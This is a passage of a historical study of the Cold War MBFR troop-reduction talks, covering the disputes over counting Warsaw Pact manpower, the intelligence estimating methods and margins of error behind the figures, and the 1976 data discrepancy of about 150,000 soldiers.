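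The calculation is less exact than it looks because, as James acknowledges, the length of front a division can hold varies widely with terrain, equipment, training and leadership. In 1970 the CIA analysts had accepted that cuts could favour an attacker, but they could not say with any confidence at what force level NATO's defence would fail. NATO was far below James's minimum of 45 divisions even before any reduction.

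An attacker also has to defend its own line. American intelligence had evidence that Soviet planners wanted twice as many troops as NATO even in quiet sectors. In the example above, this rule would require 54 divisions in the nine quiet sectors, but the attacker has only 30 in all. Soviet commanders might have abandoned the rule in a war, but if they took it seriously when deciding whether to start one, an equal ceiling would have helped to deter them. This is probably the strongest reply to the argument about a minimum force.

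NATO might also have taken its cuts from support troops, which the Western plan allowed. That was the point of Kissinger's joke about cooks. Only 46 percent of NATO's soldiers in the region served in divisions, compared with 53 percent of the Pact's. Bowman was less willing to treat any soldiers as spare, because he thought NATO needed more people to bring its units up to standard and modernise its forces.

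The British assessment put the Soviet Union's own minimum at 28 of the 31 divisions it then had in Eastern Europe: 16 to keep the communist governments in power and 12 in East Germany to face NATO. That left three that Moscow might give up, but eighteen months later the West asked for five. If the British were roughly right, the demand would have cut into the forces Moscow thought it needed, and NATO cuts could not have lowered the number required to control Eastern Europe.

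### Armaments and the nuclear offer

The East insisted that the talks cover armaments as well as men, as its own draft treaty did. It had reason to object to the Western approach, which confined the cuts to ground troops and Soviet tanks, in both of which the Pact led, and left out American nuclear weapons and aircraft.

Kissinger believed the Soviet concern was more than a bargaining position. He told his colleagues in August 1974 that the Soviets had charts showing which American weapons in Europe could hit their country. The American intelligence estimate of October 1973 had already pointed to a bargain in which nuclear withdrawals would make up for larger Soviet troop cuts.

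Washington had prepared such an offer before the formal talks opened, and in July 1973 it decided to tell key allied officials that it was willing to consider one. Officials called the offer Option III and described it as a "sweetener" for the unequal terms of the Western plan. The United States would withdraw 1,000 nuclear warheads, 54 nuclear-capable F-4 aircraft, and 36 Pershing missile launchers. Kissinger regarded it as a swap for Soviet tanks and a common ceiling.

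There was no obvious way to equate warheads with tanks, so the planners compared percentages. According to a memorandum quoted in the State Department notes to the August 1974 minutes, the package came to about 20 percent of the nuclear elements in the reduction area, to be matched against 20 percent of Soviet tanks. The match was loose, since the 36 Pershing launchers in the package were a third of the Americans' 108, and the Defense Department preferred to give up 27.

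In November 1973 American officials decided not to present the package yet, partly because they thought an early offer would waste their leverage. By August 1974 Stanley Resor, the chief American negotiator, reported little progress after nine months and wanted to give Moscow a "nuclear signal". He called tactical nuclear weapons in Europe a "wasting asset" because prominent Americans were already arguing for cuts, and if Washington waited too long it might remove the weapons anyway and get nothing in return. The West had used similar reasoning about American troops.

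The main difficulty with the package was that an agreed withdrawal would probably lead to a limit on the weapons that remained. The British raised this in 1973, and American officials still saw it as the main problem in 1974. Washington also worried that it would have to make concessions twice on the same aircraft, once in Vienna and again in the strategic arms talks, where Moscow wanted to count American systems based in Europe.

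The alternative was a smaller demand, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would each withdraw 7.5 percent of their ground troops, without equipment, and deal with tanks later. Resor's delegation thought it illogical to reduce the demand before trying the full offer.

The West presented Option III in December 1975. In February 1976 the East proposed that the two superpowers also withdraw some tanks, nuclear-capable aircraft and missile launchers, but it wanted equal numbers from each side. The East thus agreed to include weapons but rejected the unequal exchange the West had sought. The East did not accept the principle of a common ceiling until June 1978.

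The West withdrew the nuclear offer in December 1979, when it turned to a smaller first agreement. That same month, NATO decided to station new American missiles in Western Europe and to remove 1,000 nuclear warheads without a matching Soviet withdrawal. Resor had warned that the offer would lose its value over time, and he was largely right.

### Measuring power and counting people

Critics of the talks often complained both that soldiers were a poor measure of military power and that nobody could count them reliably. James lists both complaints, along with the disagreement over Eastern troop numbers, as reasons why a treaty based on manpower could be disastrous. But the complaints are independent. If both alliances had opened their personnel records and agreed on every figure, the Pact would still have had more tanks and American reinforcements would still have had to cross an ocean. And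 the West would have needed to know how many soldiers the East had even if soldiers had been a perfect measure of power.

Carrington's measure, combat effectiveness, was closer than a head count to what NATO cared about, but the two sides would have had to agree on the value of every weapon and on how well each army had trained. Tanks were a better guide than soldiers to the Pact's ability to attack. They were also easier to check, as Resor told his colleagues in 1974, though comparing different models remained a problem. The treaty that followed MBFR limited tanks and other heavy weapons.

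American intelligence agencies had long regarded manpower as the hardest standard to monitor, and James reports that they argued strongly against adopting it in the early 1970s. The negotiators might well have had less to dispute in the data if they had counted tanks instead, because tanks are easier to find and identify than soldiers, whatever their importance in a war.

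## Deciding who is a soldier and estimating how many there are

The two sides used different rules for who counted as a member of the Pact's ground forces, and both rules left the status of large groups of men in doubt. The West also had no access to Eastern personnel records, so its analysts had to estimate the numbers from intelligence. They admitted among themselves that they had little good evidence of how many soldiers Pact units had in peacetime.

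### Uniform or function

The Western rule was based on membership in a military service. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Assessed Manpower of Warsaw Pact Forces in the NATO Guidelines Area, 1983* (1984) gives the American version, which covered "all active-duty uniformed military servicemen, except naval personnel, in the area of reduction". Within that total, anyone in army uniform counted as a ground soldier, whatever his job, and anyone in air force uniform counted toward the air total.

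The East counted people as ground troops if they did work that armies normally assign to ground forces. For example, if a missile crew defending Warsaw against bombers wore army uniform, they would count as ground troops under the Western rule. Under the Eastern rule they could count as air force personnel, on the argument that defending a city against aircraft is not normally an army's work.

Suppose two armies each have 9,000 men in fighting units and need 1,000 people to run kitchens, shops and depots. One uses soldiers for those jobs and the other hires civilians. Under the uniform rule the first army has 10,000 soldiers and the second has 9,000, although they can do the same things. A functional rule would give both armies the same count, but only after the two sides had agreed whether running a kitchen is ground-force work.

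A government could exploit either rule. It could lower its total under the Western rule by putting its cooks in civilian clothes, and under the Eastern rule by arguing that more and more of its soldiers did something other than ordinary army work. The other side could not dispute that argument without knowing what each unit did. The Western rule left less to argue about, which is an advantage in a treaty between adversaries, but it suited NATO's way of organising its forces better than the Pact's.

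How much the choice mattered also depended on the ceiling. Counting an air defence crew as air force instead of army lowered the ground total but not the combined total, so it mattered for the proposed limit of 700,000 ground troops but not for the limit of 900,000 ground and air troops. Border guards and construction troops could matter for both limits, because the question was whether to count them at all.

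### The groups in doubt

Border guards and internal security troops were the largest group that the West left out of its troop totals. Hess, Brady and other outside writers also used totals that excluded them. In a data book for its own officials, NATO (1975) described these forces as trained in military tactics, equipped as a military force and due to operate under military authority in wartime. But it excluded them from the totals for both alliances that it sent to its negotiators in Vienna.

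American analysts put the East German, Polish and Czechoslovak security forces at 120,000 to 175,000 men. Some had tanks and armoured personnel carriers and could fight almost as well as regular ground troops. Adding them would have raised the Western estimate of Eastern ground forces in late 1973 by 13 to 19 percent. The effect on the balance between the alliances is harder to work out, because NATO would have had to add its own security forces too. Still, the West's decision to leave these forces out is evidence against the idea that it counted every Eastern man in uniform to make the total as large as possible.

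The 1973 American estimate also left out reservists and territorial defence forces, which were meant to protect the home country. This exclusion mattered in Poland, where territorial defence had a large role in the war plans.

The Western count did include construction troops. NATO's *Report by the Chairman of the Sub-Group on Data Support* (1977) placed construction engineers who served rear formations among the "service support" units, which formed part of each army's total. When American analysts identified two more East German construction units in the early 1980s, they added 1,650 men to their estimate. Under a functional rule, a construction unit might have been counted if it was building bridges for tanks but not if it was building blocks of flats.

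Military schools created a risk of double counting. Under NATO's instructions, the count included men on courses, in basic training, on leave or in hospital, as long as their unit still had them on its rolls. NATO could check the rolls of its own armies, but analysts estimated Eastern schools and ordinary units separately, so they could count a sergeant both in his regiment and at his school. Their figures for schools also changed considerably. Between the estimates for January 1982 and January 1983, they raised the figure for Polish schools by 2,000 people and cut the one for Czechoslovak schools by 1,500 students.

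The last group consisted of soldiers in jobs that another army might give to civilians. In the 1983 estimate, American analysts added the Soviet troops who worked in military shops, officers' clubs, garrison services, sports organisations and bands. These troops and a separate count of the garrison commandants' offices raised the Soviet total by about 9,100. The Director of Central Intelligence warned that estimates for training and rear service units might include some civilians or people already counted.

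The Western rule counted those 9,100 people if they were soldiers, so the analysts had a reason to add them. But they contributed little to the threat of a surprise attack, and counting them would have made a NATO army that hired civilians for its shops and clubs look smaller by comparison. The East had a fair point about such jobs, but a much weaker one about border troops with armoured vehicles, whom the West had left out.

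### The memorandum of December 1973

*Revised CIA/DIA Estimates of Warsaw Pact Manpower in the NATO Guidelines Area* (1973) shows the effect of these boundaries most clearly. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence organisation, wrote the memorandum in December, within weeks of the first Western proposal in Vienna, and raised their estimate of all Pact troops in the area from 1,040,000 to 1,130,000.

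| | Ground, previous | Ground, revised | Air, previous | Air, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 460,000 | 460,000 | 56,500 | 60,100 |
| East Germany | 100,000 | 90,400 | 12,000 | 38,300 |
| Poland | 210,000 | 219,100 | 25,000 | 60,500 |
| Czechoslovakia | 155,000 | 157,900 | 18,000 | 42,900 |
| Total (rounded) | 925,000 | 927,000 | 112,000 | 202,000 |

The ground total hardly changed, but the national figures within it did. The count for East Germany's army fell by almost 10,000 men because the analysts had moved East German anti-aircraft missile troops and other ground-based air defence units to the air force total. Increases for Poland and Czechoslovakia more than made up the difference.

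The air total rose by 80 percent. Analysts had believed that the Pact could run large air and air defence forces with very few support staff, but they concluded from new information that this was wrong. Part of the rise also came from the East Germans who had been reclassified as air personnel.

National air defence, the network of missiles, guns and radars that protected each country's territory, was the hardest group to classify. The agencies estimated that it employed 93,000 people in the three East European countries. They put all 22,100 East Germans in the air force column because East Germany had a joint Air and Air Defence Command. Poland and Czechoslovakia had separate air defence commands that fitted neither column, so the analysts divided their people between the two, counting 26,700 of the 45,200 Poles and 14,900 of the 25,700 Czechoslovaks as ground troops.

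In total, the agencies counted 41,600 air defence soldiers, whose existence nobody disputed, as ground forces. If they had treated Poland and Czechoslovakia as they treated East Germany, the Pact's ground total would have been about 886,000. Its lead over NATO's 777,000 would have fallen from 150,000 to 109,000, and the cut needed to reach a ceiling of 700,000 from 227,000 to 186,000. More than a quarter of the Eastern lead therefore depended on how analysts classified these soldiers.

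CIA and DIA said openly that they had little good intelligence to support the division by uniform. An analyst could recognise a missile site in a photograph and estimate the size of its crew, but could not tell from this which service the crew belonged to. A government could easily apply the Western rule to its own personnel, but applying it to another country's was much harder.

The agencies therefore suggested an alternative table with three columns, for ground forces, national air defence and air forces. They thought American intelligence could support these figures more confidently, and that both NATO and Pact negotiators would understand them more easily. The West's own analysts had thus proposed, at the start of the talks, a division close to the principle the East used.

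Changing the categories would have required the West to recount its own forces, because responsibility for air defence also varied among NATO armies, and the agencies did not yet know how a recount would affect the balance. The allies were also used to the existing categories. According to the memorandum, Eastern negotiators had not raised the question by then, perhaps because they realised that the existing categories encouraged the West to undercount Pact troops. The East later complained that the Western count was too high, but at this stage it may have had reason to avoid a rule that matched the Pact's organisation. Such a rule would have improved the overall estimate, and in December 1973 a better estimate had just added 90,000 men.

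American practice later moved toward the memorandum's suggestion. The estimate for January 1983 counted all East European national air defence personnel as air forces. It put the Pact's ground troops at 992,000, which was 65,000 more than the revised 1973 total. If the 41,600 air defence troops are also removed from the 1973 total, the increase is about 106,000.

Even that comparison is imperfect, because the 1983 estimate counted the crews of helicopters supporting ground forces as ground troops, whereas NATO's 1977 instructions had placed Pact helicopters with the air forces. Readers could not tell from the two totals alone how much of the change came from new soldiers, better intelligence or changes in classification.

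### Three figures for Poland

Reasonable totals could be far apart, as they were for Poland. The 1973 memorandum put Polish strength at 279,600 soldiers and airmen. The CIA's *Polish Peacetime and Wartime Troop Strengths* (May 1976) circulated information from a secret agent about Poland's five-year military plan, which provided for 414,000 soldiers in peacetime. Of these, 188,000 were "operational" troops, who would fight outside Poland.

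The two documents covered different years, but that explains little of the difference. According to the agent report, the levels for 1976 to 1980 were 2.6 percent above those in the previous plan, so the earlier peacetime figure must have been about 403,500, still some 124,000 higher than the American estimate for 1973.

Ordinary estimating error does not easily explain the discrepancy either. The agencies believed their totals for the East European armies were accurate to within 15 percent, which for Poland meant a range of roughly 238,000 to 322,000. Either that margin was much too small or the plan covered people the agencies had left out.

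The second explanation more likely accounts for most of the gap. The American estimate excluded the navy, territorial defence forces and paramilitary organisations. Under the Polish plan, the National Territorial Defence would deal with a massive first strike on the country while the operational troops gathered in East Germany. The report did not list every organisation within the 414,000, so one cannot subtract the excluded groups to check whether the remainder matches the American estimate. It also gave planned levels, which an army may not reach.

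The figure of 188,000 is close to the 192,400 Polish ground troops in the memorandum's three-column table, but this may be a coincidence. "Operational" describes where troops would go in a war, and could include airmen as well as soldiers.

Without either of them lying, a Polish official could therefore have said that his country had 188,000 soldiers or 414,000, based on the same plan, and an American analyst could have said 280,000. A treaty that said only "soldiers" would have let each government choose the definition that suited it.

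The agent report also contained a typing error. It gave the wartime strength of the operational troops as 423,000, which the CIA corrected to 523,000 ten months later.

### How analysts built an estimate

American analysts had no list of Eastern soldiers, so they started with military units, which they identified by combining satellite photographs with other intelligence. In the early 1960s, some relied heavily on the postal numbers of Soviet units, long after it was clear that these were of little use.

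The analysts then estimated the full size of each kind of unit from a table of organisation and equipment, which lists the posts and weapons a unit should have in wartime. A division of a given type might have 12,000 posts. Armies usually leave some posts empty in peacetime, so the analysts multiplied the number of posts by the share they assumed were filled.

The estimated number of soldiers in n units of one type is n × w × m, where w is the number of wartime posts in each unit and m is the share of those posts the army fills in peacetime. Ten divisions with 12,000 posts each at 85 percent manning give 102,000 soldiers. If the true level is 75 percent, there are only 90,000, and the estimate is 12,000 too high. A photograph showing all ten divisions and all their tanks might not reveal this error.

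Analysts repeated the calculation for artillery, engineers, signals and other units outside the divisions, then added headquarters, depots, schools, hospitals and ministries. Where they had separate evidence of a force's total strength, they could compare it with the sum of their estimates, but they could not tell from a mismatch which estimate was wrong.

Western estimates of Pact manning were weak because intelligence agencies had spent years preparing for a possible war and mainly wanted to know how large Pact units would be after mobilisation. In November 1974 an intelligence analyst described the consequences to senior officials in an essay called "Beans and Bean Counters", which appears in CIA's *Warsaw Pact Theater Forces* (1974). For the Soviet forces in Eastern Europe, analysts had used an estimated wartime strength and given little thought to how many men were there in peacetime.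 Few of the available manning figures had what the essay called "any decent evidence" behind them.

NATO and the CIA also categorised Soviet divisions differently. In a comparison from May 1972, the CIA noted that NATO placed a Soviet division in its highest category if it was 75 to 100 percent manned. The CIA's own top category required a division to be at or near full strength. A division with 10,000 posts could therefore have anywhere from 7,500 to 10,000 men and still be in NATO's highest category.

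Even after ten years of work, the 1983 estimate still depended on such assumptions. It put Soviet motorised rifle divisions at 85 percent of their wartime strength and tank divisions at 90 percent. This gave a total of 280,500 men in the Soviet divisions in the area, which implies about 320,000 wartime posts. An error of five percentage points in the manning levels would have changed the Soviet total by about 16,000 men.

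The analysts had made this kind of mistake the previous year. They saw that Soviet divisions were reorganising and gaining new subunits, and assumed that the number of men was growing in proportion. More direct evidence then suggested that part of the expansion had added no soldiers. The analysts lowered their estimate for the divisions by 11,800 men, or 100 to 700 per division.

The overall estimate of Soviet ground troops nevertheless rose by 3,000. Much of the offsetting increase came from the shops, clubs, bands and commandants' offices, and most of the rest came from newly identified training areas, depots and other units. The analysts now believed that Soviet divisions in Central Europe had fewer men than they had previously thought, but anyone who saw only the totals would have concluded that the Soviet army there had grown slightly.

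Troops outside the divisions were harder to estimate. In October 1972, the CIA (1972) reported that it knew little about how many support units the Pact kept in peacetime or how many men they had. Troops outside divisions made up roughly half of those analysts had to count. In the 1983 figures, they were 42 percent of Soviet ground troops in the area and 55 percent of East European ones.

### What the margins of error meant

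In the 1973 memorandum, the agencies expected their figures for operational units and their direct support to be within 10 percent of the truth. The margin was 15 to 25 percent for headquarters, rear services and higher-level support, depending on the type of unit, and 25 percent for ministries, academies, schools, medical services and other national organisations.

CIA and DIA put the margin of error for whole forces at 10 percent for the Soviet Union and 15 percent for the East Europeans. The Soviet figure was more reliable because the Soviet forces stationed abroad had left most of their ministries and schools at home. The Soviet total of 520,000 could have been from 468,000 to 572,000, and the East European total of 609,000 from about 518,000 to 700,000.

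These margins applied to ground and air forces together. Applying the same percentages to ground troops alone gives a Pact total of between 811,000 and 1,043,000, with a central estimate of 927,000. Even the lowest figure was above NATO's 777,000. On the Western definitions, the analysts had good reason to believe that the East had more ground soldiers, but the lead could have been anywhere from 34,000 to 266,000.

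Such uncertainty was acceptable in a debate about whether the Pact was ahead, but not under a common ceiling of 700,000, because the required Eastern cut would have ranged from 111,000 to 343,000 men. These extremes were unlikely, since the Soviet and East European estimates would both have to be wrong by the full margin in the same direction. But the errors were not fully independent. If analysts misjudged how the Pact manned a certain kind of unit, they repeated the mistake for every unit of that kind.

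The margins also left out disagreements over definition, such as whether members of an air defence regiment were ground troops and whether a treaty ought to include border guards. Better photographs could reduce doubt about the regiment's size, but they could not resolve these disagreements. The West could have improved its intelligence greatly and still disagreed with the East by tens of thousands of men.

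After correcting their assumptions about Soviet divisions in 1983, the analysts reported that they had become less certain about Soviet forces. They had learned that visible changes in a unit's structure were a poor guide to how many people it had, but they still had to rely on those changes as the first sign that the number might have changed.

### How far the American figures moved

The largest known change in the ground estimate came in July 1973, when the CIA added 70,000 Soviet soldiers. Odeen and Sonnenfeldt reported the change in a memorandum that also described its effect on a plan to cut American and Soviet forces by an equal percentage until the two sides reached parity. The percentage rose from about 15 to between 35 and 50, which raised the American cut from 32,000 men to between 60,000 and 100,000.

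Parity probably meant equal totals for the two alliances. If so, the old figures imply that planners had thought the Pact was only about 30,000 ahead, and 70,000 more Soviet soldiers would have more than tripled that lead.

The White House worried about how to explain this. According to *MBFR, September 1973–January 1977*, Kissinger asked his staff on 23 July whether they would tell the allies about the new intelligence. Odeen said they would explain that a review had uncovered the problem. Kissinger doubted this would help unless James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, also said it in a speech, and Odeen thought it was too late for that. "It will make us look like fools," said Brent Scowcroft, another member of the staff.

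Five months later, the United States raised its air estimate by 90,000. This was its second upward revision of this size in half a year, and neither followed a known arrival of Eastern troops. Eastern negotiators did not see these papers, but if they learned how often the Western figures had changed, they had good reason to doubt them.

Tank estimates changed less than troop estimates in the same period. In May 1974, CIA and DIA (1974) raised their joint figure for Pact tanks in active units in the area from 15,500 to 16,000, or 3 percent. The July revision of Soviet ground troops had been 18 percent. This supports the view that tanks would have been easier to count, though it does not show that the tank figures were exact. The CIA's 1970 total had been 13,797, and the later increase may have reflected better intelligence as well as new tanks.

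"Beans and Bean Counters" recalls that the agencies warned early on against manpower ceilings, except in plans that tied the men to specific units. Policymakers later forgot that the agencies had told them the margins of error were wide, and blamed the analysts for failing to produce a reliable count.

Each new report led the analysts to adjust the estimate again, and policymakers took each adjustment as further proof of incompetence. The author feared that this pressure would lead analysts to refine the numbers beyond what the evidence could support. Over the two years to late 1974, the effort had taken up a very large share of the time CIA and DIA analysts had for studying these forces, but he thought it had produced their best estimates yet.

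DIA tried to keep its figures consistent with those it had already published for military planners, while the CIA office was readier to change its figures when it had new evidence or a new method. During the first negotiating session in Vienna, both agencies and a Pentagon task force sent the American delegation data, much of it conflicting. The confusion led the agencies to coordinate their work. The essay is clearly more sympathetic to the CIA, so its complaints about DIA call for some caution, though its author admitted that the CIA had biases too.

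He also recalled a case in which an Eastern announcement had been closer to the truth than the American estimate. Between 1954 and 1959, the Soviet Union said it was cutting its armed forces by more than two million men. There was good evidence that large cuts were taking place, but American military estimators kept using the total of 4.2 million they had used since 1948. Because they had missed an earlier Soviet increase during the Korean War, subtracting the announced cuts from their old total would have given a figure that was obviously too low.

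By the mid-1960s, most of the military offices were ready to accept the figure of 3.6 million that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had given for January 1960. Each American service still insisted that the cuts had fallen on a Soviet service other than its own counterpart. The episode showed that American estimators could hold on to a number that was too high for years and that a figure announced by Moscow could be accurate, though it did not prove that later Eastern figures were.

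### Agreeing on a number within NATO

The allies had to present one set of figures in Vienna, so American estimates were only part of the process. The CIA's undated background note *Intelligence and the MBFR Talks* refers to both the intelligence methods and the "bureaucratic mechanism" behind NATO's agreed estimates.

NATO's data sub-group completed its first draft of figures for Pact ground forces in October 1972, but its members disputed some of them (NATO, 1973). At that stage the sub-group had the data it required on all the Pact countries for the end of 1971, but its information on NATO's own members was incomplete.

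The 1975 data book shows that the allies had agreed on tables for the organisation of Pact units, which they used to estimate how many people were on active duty, but had no agreed figures for the wartime strength of the East European forces. The book compared its active-duty estimates for the Pact with NATO figures that were not all counted in the same way. Most NATO countries reported people actually on active duty, including those on leave or in hospital, while the American figures gave authorised peacetime strength.

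Politics had long affected NATO's view of Eastern strength. The alliance recorded its agreed intelligence in a series of documents called MC-161. In theory these guided military planners, but according to the 1974 essay, European governments also used them in arguments over their defence budgets. Each country wanted the documents to describe the largest possible threat to itself. In the 1950s and 1960s, the Europeans could also cite an overwhelming Soviet threat to argue that spending more on conventional forces would be hopeless.

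Washington wanted its European allies to spend more, so it had an interest in a lower, less discouraging estimate of Warsaw Pact strength. When American officials tried to revise the figures, the Europeans accused them of "cooking the books". Both the Americans and the Europeans had a motive, so neither set of numbers can be assumed to be neutral.

The motives were different in MBFR, where a higher Eastern total strengthened the case for larger Eastern cuts. The essay argued that the process had nevertheless improved. The allies debated the MBFR figures on their merits and mostly accepted the American ones. But much of the best evidence came from American satellites and other secret sources, which Washington was reluctant to share. It had recently shown some of it to West Germany, and the essay predicted that the Germans would want more and the other Europeans would resent being left out.

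The air force estimates show that separate national figures could be helpful as well as troublesome. In late 1973 the United States still put Pact air personnel at 111,500, while West Germany had disclosed an estimate of 180,000. The revised American figure of 202,000 brought the two much closer. The CIA and DIA prepared an explanation that they could give the allies without revealing sensitive information, and suggested that the change of 2,000 in the ground total might be too small to mention.

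A single page in the CIA files shows a sharper disagreement. It contains instructions for the American delegation at a NATO data conference in case the majority voted for totals materially higher than those agreed in June. The delegation was to reserve its position formally, state that it did not consider the majority's data the most accurate available, and put forward its own figures. It could consult the British in advance and was to welcome their support. The page is undated and does not show whether the vote took place or whether the Americans used the reservation.

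Even so, the instruction is relevant to the Eastern charge that the West used the data dispute to delay the talks. At least once, Washington was willing to oppose its allies openly within NATO to keep the estimate of Eastern troops from rising. This is hard to reconcile with a common Western plan to exaggerate the numbers, though it also means that some allies wanted a total that American analysts thought was too high.

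## The 1976 declaration and the gap of 150,000 soldiers

For the first two and a half years of the formal talks, the East refused to say how many soldiers it had in the reduction area. It presented a count in June 1976. Brady gives the figures as 805,000 ground and 182,300 air personnel on 1 January 1976, or 987,300 in all. The West had put the Pact's ground troops at 925,000 in 1973, so the Eastern ground figure was 120,000 lower.

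Western governments did not believe the Eastern declaration. Roy Mason, the British defence secretary, had told Parliament in October 1975 that NATO had about 780,000 ground troops in Central Europe and that the Pact had about 150,000 more (Hansard, *NATO and Warsaw Pact Force Levels*). In August 1976, two months after the declaration, a CIA briefing still gave the Pact 950,000 and NATO 790,000 (CIA, 1976).

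In December the West presented revised figures in Vienna but did not publish them. The New Zealand newspaper Press reported in *Vienna talks on troop levels adjourned* (1976) that the delegations then left for a six-week Christmas recess, each side blaming the other for the deadlock.

### The figures of December 1976

The table sets the Eastern declaration beside the Western figures, all for 1 January 1976.

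| | Pact, Eastern count | Pact, Western count | Difference | NATO, Western count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | 805,000 | more than 960,000 | more than 155,000 | 791,500 |
| Air | 182,300 | 200,000 | 17,700 | 190,300 |
| Total | 987,300 | more than 1,160,000 | more than 172,700 | 981,800 |
| Ground cut needed to reach 700,000 | 105,000 | more than 260,000 | more than 155,000 | 91,500 |

The Western ground total for the Pact follows from Brady's statement that, on Western figures, the East would have had to remove more than 260,000 men to reach the ceiling. She also gives the air discrepancy of 17,700. The totals NATO presented in Vienna for its own forces are listed in a Polish General Staff report of March 1980, which the CIA (1980) obtained from an agent and translated. The ground figure in that report is consistent with Brady's estimate that the West would have had to cut about 91,000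 men.

Some summaries of the exchange give 815,000 for the Eastern ground total, and 956,000 ground and 224,000 air personnel for the Western estimate. The 815,000 is probably a copying error, because Press printed 805,000 in December 1976 and only that figure adds up to 987,300 with the air personnel. A Western ground total of 956,000 would require a cut of 256,000, slightly less than Brady's figure. An air total of 224,000 would make the air discrepancy 41,700 instead of 17,700. That total may come from a later year, since the American estimate of Pact air personnel had reached 246,000 by January 1983. None of these differences changes the argument much.

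Two quantities were both about 150,000 and are easy to confuse. The first was the Pact's lead over NATO in ground troops, which Western officials were putting at somewhat more than 150,000 in December 1976, when Willem de Vos van Steenwijk, the chief Dutch delegate, briefed reporters. The second, the data discrepancy, was the difference between the Western and Eastern counts of the Pact's soldiers. The two were similar in size because the Eastern count of the Pact's ground troops was only 13,500 higher than NATO's count of its own. If the Eastern figures were right, the Pact had almost none of the lead that the West wanted to remove.

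De Vos confused matters slightly by telling the reporters that NATO's ground forces still numbered about 770,000, as in 1973. The West more likely presented the figure of 791,500, since both Brady and the Polish report support it.

### What the gap did to the cuts

Under a common ceiling, each additional soldier counted in the Eastern force was one more that the East had to remove. By its own figures, the East had to remove 105,000 ground troops, or 13 percent of its force, and NATO had to remove 91,500, or 12 percent. By Western figures, the East had to remove more than 260,000, or 27 percent. The West would have asked for almost three Eastern soldiers for each Western one, while the East thought it was offering a little more than one.

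Under the proposed limit of 900,000 ground and air personnel combined, the two sides' cuts would have been even closer in size by the Eastern figures, at 87,300 for the Pact and 81,800 for NATO. By the Western figures, the Pact would again have had to remove more than 260,000.

Brady treats the cuts as the crux of the data dispute because the East's 1976 figures let it accept the Western ceiling, as it did in June 1978, and still make a cut nearly the same size as NATO's.

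Accepting the Eastern data, as the East required in return, would also have made it hard for the West to complain later. If NATO believed the Pact was above the ceiling from the first day, it could have said so only by disputing the figures it had just accepted.

### Attempts to reconcile the figures

In March 1978 both sides broke their totals down further. According to Brady, the discrepancy was greatest in the Soviet and Polish forces. This made some explanations less likely. If Western analysts had inflated every Eastern army by the same percentage, for instance, the East German and Czechoslovak figures should have differed by that percentage too.

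The West then asked for figures by division and a long discussion of each side's counting rules, to find where the two counts differed. Suppose one side counts 220,000 soldiers in an army and the other counts 150,000. If both count 100,000 in the divisions, the difference of 70,000 must lie elsewhere, and the negotiators can move on to schools, depots and headquarters. If their counts of the divisions differ by 70,000, they need to discuss how fully the army mans them.

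The East replied that the West was using the data dispute to collect intelligence on how the Pact organised its forces. It also pointed out that the West could not promise the next set of figures would resolve anything, and called the exercise useless.

The charge of intelligence gathering was partly fair. A list of how many men each division had in peacetime would have shown which divisions could fight at once and which needed reservists. CIA analysts badly wanted that information and had little good evidence of it. Even if the West asked for the figures in good faith, it would have learned a good deal that the East had military reasons to hide. But any ceiling on soldiers requires some disclosure of where they are, and the East was asking the West to accept a treaty without a way to check the East's figures.

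The other objection was that no one could guarantee that divisional figures would settle the matter. This was true, but the objection was weaker because the figures would still have shown both sides where to look next, as the breakdown of 1978 had.

The Polish report hints at what the next step might have shown. It divides each country's ground forces into two categories, which it does not define. Before 1980 the agreed Polish figures were 115,000 in the first category and 33,600 in the second. According to the Director of Central Intelligence, American analysts estimated that Poland had 99,000 soldiers in divisions in January 1983 and 135,000 outside them. If the first category meant combat formations, the East had declared at least as many men in it as the Americans counted in Polish divisions, and the disagreement was almost entirely about soldiers outside those formations.

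The Soviet figures follow the same pattern. The East listed 344,600 soldiers in its first category and 81,700 in its second, while the American estimate was 280,500 in divisions and 207,000 outside them. This reading is a guess, since the first category may also have included brigades and army-level units. But if it is roughly right, figures for the divisions would have shifted the argument to support troops, where both sides' definitions were least clear.

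### The update of 1980

The East made the next attempt in February 1980, when Tadeusz Strulak, the Polish ambassador to the talks, proposed that each side update the figures for its own forces to 1 January. In public the East argued that data from 1976 were too old for negotiations in 1980.

The Polish report shows that Moscow had another reason. Lieutenant General Nikolai Chervov, who handled the talks for the Soviet General Staff, told Polish officers in March that NATO had added 45,000 troops since January 1976, 26,000 of them in the last two years. The report gives an Eastern estimate of 833,500 for NATO's ground forces in January 1980, compared with the 791,500 NATO had presented for January 1976. New data would show that growth, which the East could use to demand equal reductions. Chervov also expected the West to hand over a breakdown that included its divisions and ask for the same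 in return. The Soviet officers told the Poles that the Pact should prepare for this.

The two sides exchanged their new figures in June 1980. Brady reports that their counts of the Pact's ground troops still differed by about 150,000. After four years of discussion, they had located much of the discrepancy but had not reduced it.

### Different counting rules

Brady suggests that the discrepancy may come from the two counting rules, since the West counted by uniform and the East by function. In December 1973, the CIA and DIA estimated that the Pact had 927,000 ground troops, including 41,600 Polish and Czechoslovak air defence soldiers. That estimate is 122,000 more than the East declared. If the air defence soldiers are counted in the air forces instead, as a functional rule would allow, the difference falls to 81,000.

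The East's air figures do not support the idea that it counted national air defence troops as air personnel. This would appear to explain a third of the gap. However, if the East had moved these troops from its ground total to its air total, it should have declared more air personnel than the West counted, and it declared 17,700 fewer. Adding all national air defence troops to the air forces in the 1973 estimate gives about 243,000, which is 61,000 more than the East declared.

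So reclassifying soldiers can move part of the discrepancy from one column to the other, but it cannot reduce the combined difference of more than 172,000. Counting rules could explain that difference only if the West counted people whom the East left out of both columns.

Poland certainly kept some personnel out of the talks. In the Polish report, Soviet officers mention the staff and students of Polish aviation schools, whom Poland had left out because it classed the schools as territorial defence. The American estimate of 1973 also excluded territorial defence, but it included military schools, so it probably counted these people. The Soviet officers had a figure of 13,000 in mind, which would be about a fifth of the difference between the American estimate for Poland and the figure the East used before 1980.

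Poland had many more men whom the East could have left out in this way. Its plan for 1976 to 1980 provided for 414,000 soldiers in peacetime, while the Eastern figure for Polish ground and air forces was 215,900. Some of the difference was the navy, which both sides agreed to exclude. But nearly half of the planned force was outside the declared total, so a small difference in how the two sides defined territorial defence could have changed the count by tens of thousands of men.

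This explanation fits the Soviet forces less well. They were abroad, so they had no home territory to defend there, and most of their ministries and schools were in the Soviet Union. American analysts did count soldiers in shops, clubs and bands, whom the East might have excluded. But their reassessment of those troops added only about 9,100 men and came in the 1983 estimate, too late to explain a difference that already existed in 1976.

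### Western overestimates

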